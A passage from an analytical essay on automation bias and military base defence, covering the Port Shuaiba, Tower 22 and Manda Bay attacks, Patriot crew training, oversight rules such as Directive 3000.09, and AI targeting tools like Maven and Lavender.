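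Scarcity also mattered. Baldwin cites reporting that Central Command had too few EAGLS launchers, which fire guided rockets at drones, to send one to the port. But there were some nearby. A photograph in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military to continue dispatching counter-drone capabilities to the Middle East* (2026) shows soldiers firing one during an exercise in Kuwait in December 2025. Army Recognition's *U.S. Deploys EAGLS Counter-Drone Air Defense System to Protect Middle East Bases* (2026) reports that Central Command confirmed in January that it had placed them at several sites in the region. Planners therefore had to decide which sites would get them, much as Army Central had done before Tower 22.

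By April a Pentagon task force had committed more than $600 million to drone defences for the war and for sites in the United States. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that protecting 100 military installations against small drones would cost up to $7.4 billion, plus $500 million a year, according to Small Wars Journal's *CBO* (2026). That initial cost is up to $74 million per installation, and a jet-powered Shahed is harder to stop than the small drones in the estimate. Equipment also takes time to arrive after it is funded. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran’s Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* notes that the Tower 22 attack sped up American work on drone defences, but Port Shuaiba reportedly still lacked enough of them two years later.

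A shortage of air defences is a weaker excuse at Port Shuaiba than at Tower 22. Tower 22 was an established outpost that had to be protected where it was, whereas commanders had only just chosen to put the 103rd's headquarters in the port. If they had no launcher to spare, they could have sent the unit to Jordan or Saudi Arabia with the other troops, or delayed the move until engineers had built a stronger roof. Soldiers told CBS News that nobody had explained the choice of location, though commanders may have had good reasons to keep a supply headquarters near a working harbour. Overhead cover also requires no radar or missiles, although engineers and materials can be scarce too.

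The watch team at Tower 22 did nothing about the object their radar detected, so they were not relying too much on the radar. Knowing how often it missed drones might have made them check the screen more carefully, but they would still have been tired and unsure who was in charge. The Army's failure was to leave the base with only jammers for months after the danger had increased. It is unclear whether it did so because it trusted the jammers or because it had nothing else to send, though the refusal four months earlier suggests the second.

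### Manda Bay, where attackers came on foot

A base can be just as unprepared when automated defences play little part. At 05:20 on 5 January 2020, 30 to 40 fighters from the Somali group al-Shabaab attacked a US site at Manda Bay in Kenya. They shelled the main American camp and stormed an airfield about a mile away, where they killed a soldier and two contractors and destroyed six American aircraft. The fighters at the airfield met no opposition for nearly 20 minutes, until a small team of US Marines arrived from the camp. A response force from Djibouti did not land until that evening.

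The U.S. Army's *Independent Review of the U.S. Africa Command Army Regulation 15-6 Investigation* (2021) blamed complacency, poor decisions and a lack of oversight for the airfield's weak protection. "Complacency" here has its everyday sense of feeling too safe, not the narrower sense of checking a machine too rarely. Nobody had attacked the base in its 16 years, and its personnel could get passes to visit a nearby village and beach.

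Sixteen years without an attack made a very high risk unlikely, but were compatible with a considerable one. If the chance of an attack had been 17% every year, the base would still have had about a 5% chance of getting through all 16 years without one (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). The risk had probably also grown. Several intelligence reports before the attack pointed to al-Shabaab's intentions and preparations.

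The reviewer agreed that complacency contributed to a poor understanding of the threat, but thought inadequate analysis of those reports mattered more. There were too few analysts, some people lacked access to the intelligence, and nobody passed all of it to the leaders responsible for protecting the base. Some Port Shuaiba survivors allege similar failures with the January warnings, but those at Manda Bay are confirmed by a published review.

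Requests for better protection had also stalled at Manda Bay. Expensive projects were still going through the military's slow process for approving construction, and the reviewer found no evidence that those in charge of base defence had taken cheaper steps in the meantime. They had never rehearsed their defence plan. When the attack began, one of the sergeants in charge drove back to the camp to report it in person, although he could have used a radio or a mobile phone.

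## Training, staffing and rules meant to prevent over-reliance

After the attack on Tower 22, the US Army shortened shifts and added training, much as it had changed Patriot training after the shootdowns of 2003. Such remedies target different errors. Training crews to question a system's labels may prevent commission errors, such as firing at a friendly aircraft, but it does little for a commander whose sensors give no warning. Extra soldiers on a border can help even if the sensors miss an attack and the commander expects none. Patriot offers the longest record of how such remedies have worked.

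### What changed for Patriot crews

New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes a swift effort after earlier accidents to find the problem and apply the lessons, which is partly true of Patriot. Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system is not always right, which he thinks may be the most important change. Trainers added incidents like those of 2003 to their exercises and taught crews to query the computer before accepting its label for a track. The Army also added oversight of decisions to fire. But it did not make training much longer, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

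The Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, also found in a test of one software version that Patriot had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. In 2017 crews using a later version hit all five of their live targets, but DOT&E still judged their training inadequate for complex engagements, as it had in three earlier tests. A year later it reported that the "long-standing shortfalls" in training continued and that there were new problems with how well the system suited its users.

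Five hits out of five show that the interceptors worked, but they are much weaker evidence that a crew can pick out one enemy among many friendly aircraft. The testers had asked for exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, target launches at times the crew did not know in advance, and a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for 14 years earlier. They also wanted test crews with a realistic range of skill.

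These findings show that the training problem lasted, but not whether the changes helped. Judging that would require the rate of wrong shots before and after the changes, in comparable tests. The Army was also changing the equipment. The version that DOT&E tested in 2017 was meant to improve IFF and reduce false tracks, which would help even a poorly trained crew. Ding (2024) argues that such design choices were central to the risk of accidents in the Patriot and Vincennes cases, the 2017 collision of the US destroyer McCain and the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The 1991 clock error supports his argument, since more practice at the console would not have revealed it.

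Hawley's team tried a different kind of training, which he describes in Armed Forces Journal. Soldiers from a working Patriot unit practised on separate simulators while experts watched and corrected them, a method called deliberate practice. Hawley reports that the soldiers performed well and responded well to the training, but his team had helped design the training it was judging, and he gives no scores. Units could obtain the simulators afterwards, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

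### Eight months or thirty-one

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) compared how long different organisations took to prepare people for similar work.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
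| US air traffic controller on long-distance routes | 28 to 40 months |

More than half of the American enlisted course covered maintenance instead of how to fight an air battle. Israeli officers came from the best sergeants and spent a year in their unit before they could serve on a crew that answered real alerts. They also took regular practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. Basic expertise in a complex job takes a minimum of about 5,000 hours of practice, or more than two years, according to research that Hawley and colleagues cite.

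They did not claim that Israel had found the right length of apprenticeship, nor did they compare how many mistakes the two armies' crews made. A longer apprenticeship should help a crew recognise a false label. It may do less to prevent omission errors, since experienced pilots in one study missed more unannounced problems than inexperienced ones did.

The US Army has since announced that from 1 October 2026 it will merge the jobs of soldiers who run Patriot's control station and those who run its launchers, according to Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026). Soldiers who can do both jobs are easier to assign, but each has more to learn. Control station work depends on software, while launcher work is largely mechanical, and Small Wars Journal warns that crews already deployed in the Middle East may not have time to learn the other job.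 If total training time stays the same, each soldier will have less practice at deciding whether the computer is wrong.

### Exercises in which the machine is wrong

The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot crews train with confusing exercises that include "unbriefed surprises", faults they haven't been told to expect. Hawley and colleagues warn that such surprises soon become routine. If trainers add the false missile track of 2003 to the syllabus, crews learn to spot that fault and may miss the next one. They estimate that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start gaming the exercise instead of solving the problem.

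Crews also need to know how often, why and in what conditions the system fails. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments in which people coped with an imperfect aid if they had been told its faults. An aid that was right less than 75% of the time was worse than none. Skitka's results imply a similar break-even point, at about 80%. If jamming reduces the sensors' accuracy below such a level, a commander would do better to switch to patrols and sentries than to teach people to use the sensors more carefully.

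To practise handling failures, crews must meet them more often in training than they would in war. But if a third of the tracks in an exercise are false and the real figure is one in a thousand, crews may learn to reject good advice. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling crews the real rate and by scoring them on correct advice they reject as well as wrong advice they accept. Hawley and colleagues doubted that even well-prepared operators could always adjust their trust to the situation, and called for more research.

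Most of these exercises involve a wrong output, but training against late calls for help would have to involve a system that fails to raise an alert. Trainers could disable a stretch of cameras without triggering an alarm, send people towards the fence, and time how long staff take to ask for reinforcements. Warnings alone are unlikely to be enough, because telling the students in Skitka's study that their automated aid could fail did not measurably reduce their omission errors.

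Armies also need to record how well crews perform in training, not just whether they attend. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, note that the Patriot test unit of 2005–06 completed its training events but missed its goals. A record of completed events alone would have made the unit look ready.

### More soldiers, and soldiers who are awake

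Since October 2023 Israel's army has kept many more soldiers around Gaza than the 671 who were on the border on the morning of the 7 October attack, and it has held ground inside the Strip as a buffer. The extra troops address the shortage that delayed the response. Each extra kilometre of buffer gives them about ten more minutes to respond to attackers on foot, but a minute and a half if the attackers ride motorcycles at 40 kilometres an hour.

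The lack of another attack on the same scale is weak evidence that these changes work, because the war also destroyed much of Hamas's force. A better test would be for an inspector to arrive unannounced before dawn and time how quickly soldiers man their positions. The army neglected its dawn alert before 2023, and it could likewise let troop numbers fall after several quiet years, especially if a rebuilt fence works well and soldiers are needed on another front.

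The field observers reported what they saw, both in the months before the attack and on the morning itself, so training them to be more vigilant would not address the problem. A direct line to an officer outside their chain of command would have done more to get their early warnings acted on. Moving their command posts further from the fence, or defending the posts against infantry, would have kept the observers reporting for longer on 7 October.

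Extra staff help only if they can stay alert. The watch team at Tower 22 was exhausted, which suggests that a crew's rest can matter as much as its training. In TWZ's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, a senior Army officer, Mingus, calls Patriot the service's "most stressed force element". In July 2025 the Army had 14 Patriot battalions available, and one had been in the Middle East for nearly 500 days. A larger force could rotate crews more often, but new battalions also need experienced people, who must come from the existing ones.

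### Deciding first and checking separately

Operators can write down their own judgement before they see the computer's advice. This is meant to reduce commission errors by making them look at the evidence first. The aircraft experiment with the public and the West Point cadets used this order, and some people still switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. No participants saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how many errors the order prevented. Deciding first also takes time, which a crew facing a ballistic missile doesn't have.

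A second check helps only if it can catch failures that the first one misses. Suppose two people each miss 40% of a system's failures. If their misses are independent, 16% of failures will get past both of them. If they rely on the same screen and are busy at the same moments, that share could be close to 40%. In Skitka's study, pairs did no better than individuals. A check against a different radar, or a call to a unit that can see the area, is more likely to be independent.

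The strictest check on Patriot, an Army system, came from the Air Force, which imposed restrictions after the second shootdown. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. These restrictions bring in people who know where friendly aircraft are, but a crew that cannot reach the Air Force may be unable to fire.

Manufacturers have also tried to make people pay attention by adding warnings. Kahn and colleagues describe how US road-safety regulators linked drivers' foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update came with no training, and drivers could ignore the instructions. Four months later the regulators opened an investigation into the update.

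Too many alerts can make a danger harder to recognise. When Air France Flight 447 lost reliable speed readings over the Atlantic in 2009, the crew faced so many warnings that they struggled to recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and it crashed. The crewman on USS Stark who silenced his missile alarm because it distracted him had a milder form of the same problem.

### The devil's advocate unit

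After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence created a small unit, known as the devil's advocate unit, to argue against its own assessments. The unit's officers can use the same reports as the main analysts to argue for the opposite conclusion. The unit is meant to catch wrong beliefs about the enemy, which explained more of the failures in 1973 and 2023 than overtrust in sensors did.

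The unit had existed for about half a century when the army misjudged Hamas, so it was not a reliable safeguard. Any successes would be hard to count. If a dissenting paper persuades a commander to reinforce a border and the enemy then calls off an attack, the paper looks like a false alarm, as Elazar's mobilisation in May 1973 did.

If a unit is assigned to dissent whatever the evidence, it is as likely to warn in a quiet year as before a war, so by Bayes' rule its warning alone gives a commander no reason to change his estimate. Any value has to come from its argument, which might point to a fact that the accepted theory can't explain or an observation that would distinguish that theory from the dissenter's. On the night before Hamas attacked in October 2023, a dissenter could have asked what Hamas would be doing if it were about to attack, and which of those things had already happened.

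Dissent also needs to lead to action. The temporary red teams of September 2023 examined the question and agreed with the accepted view. Even if they had disagreed, someone would still have had to move troops. One solution is to agree beforehand on small precautions that a serious dissent will trigger, such as one extra company for a week. Commanders can then act without first admitting that their theory is wrong.

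### What the rules require

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2023 version also calls for realistic testing and adequate training, and for senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The review requirement exempts many supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, the category closest to Patriot and Aegis. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 that was due by early September, so the 2023 wording may be out of date.

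Two international texts mention automation bias by name: the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and a text from UN talks on autonomous weapons. Kahn and colleagues quote both in their paper on the cadets.

| Text | What it requires or asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Human judgement over force, testing, training, and senior review of some weapons | The US Defense Department, whose leaders can change it or waive the review |
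| Political Declaration, 2023 | Enough training for users to understand a system's limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias" | Nobody legally, though nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024 |
| UN negotiating text, May 2025 | Measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" | Nobody, because it was a provisional draft |

The UN wording is broader than the declaration's, since a state could meet it through design or procedure as well as training. "As much as possible" leaves each state to decide how much to do. The quoted clauses also leave out algorithm aversion, which can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues suggest that one reason for the focus on over-reliance is that people tend to blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action.

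A vague rule may change little, as Patriot's history shows. Hawley writes that automated air defences had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, it had little effect on how developers built the systems or how crews used them. Officials could claim to meet it by having a "warm body" at the console. A stricter rule would specify something an inspector could measure, such as how often crews reject wrong advice in unannounced tests.

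### Maven, with 20 people in place of 2,000

The Maven Smart System is American decision-support software that uses computer vision and machine learning to help identify targets. Because it does not fire weapons, the directive's rules for autonomous weapons fit it poorly, but the Political Declaration covers military AI more generally.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with only 20 people and performed about as well as the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had needed more than 2,000. They also say Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. If both figures described the same work, the staff time per target would have fallen ten-thousandfold. The figures probably measure different things or count the same improvement twice. Computers and communications also improved over the two decades between the cases, so Maven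 may not account for all of the gain.

In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on an account by Manson, say that senior commanders received information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and that such software helped US forces attack thousands of targets quickly. This shows that the system was fast, but judging its accuracy would require knowing how many of the targets were wrong and how many would have been wrong without it.

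A smaller staff has less time for each decision. Suppose a cell handles 1,000 possible targets a day and each person works ten hours. With 2,000 people it has 20 hours of staff time for each target, and with 20 people it has 12 minutes. Checking does not necessarily suffer as much, because many of the 2,000 were presumably finding, copying and passing on information rather than judging it. But some of that work also caught mistakes. A clerk who copies a location by hand may notice that it belongs to a hospital.

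There are good reasons to think systems like Maven reduce error. Software doesn't tire after ten hours, and it can compare every proposed target with a list of protected sites. It removes some of the spoken reports through which people pass on mistakes, as when a sailor on Vincennes told his captain that a climbing airliner was descending. It could also help prevent missed attacks by showing one person scattered warning signs, like those of the night before 7 October, although that person would still need to believe an attack was possible.

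Human review may not prevent over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors often look plausible, so a reviewer may have nothing obvious to catch. The check isn't independent if the reviewer sees only the image and label that the software selected. Feedback on bombing errors is also poor. A crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft usually learns of it within hours, but a staff that bombs the wrong building may never find out and can go on trusting a system that fails often.

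Faster targeting can also produce more mistakes even when the error rate falls. If a staff chooses 100 targets and 5% are wrong, it makes five mistakes. If software cuts the rate to 2% and the staff then attacks 1,000 targets, it makes 20. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the extra strikes were necessary, which commanders should judge rather than the software's designers.

Some mistakes that look like automation bias come from a commander's decision about how much risk to accept. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that suggested suspected militants as targets in Gaza, said operators had only seconds to review each suggestion. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect and attribute the results to the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If a commander accepts names rated 90% likely to be correct, about one in ten will be wrong even if the ratings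 are accurate. Training operators to doubt the machine would not change that threshold.

The remedies for air defence crews suit Maven in some ways better than they suit Patriot. A Patriot crew can't postpone its decision about an incoming ballistic missile, but a staff planning to attack a fixed building can often delay the attack, which gives it time to make its own judgement first and check a second source. This works only if commanders use some of the time the software saves for checking instead of for more targets. The staff has much less time when the target is a moving launcher that is about to fire.

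Training also has to change. Trainees can learn which tracks were friendly at the end of a Patriot exercise, but a targeting staff in a real war has no list of correct answers to check against. The staff could choose some of the system's suggestions at random and have a separate team investigate them from the original evidence, without seeing the software's conclusions. If the team examined 50 out of 1,000 and found two errors, the best estimate of the error rate would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%. That range is wide, but a larger sample would narrow it, and officers would have a measured failure rate on which to base their trust.
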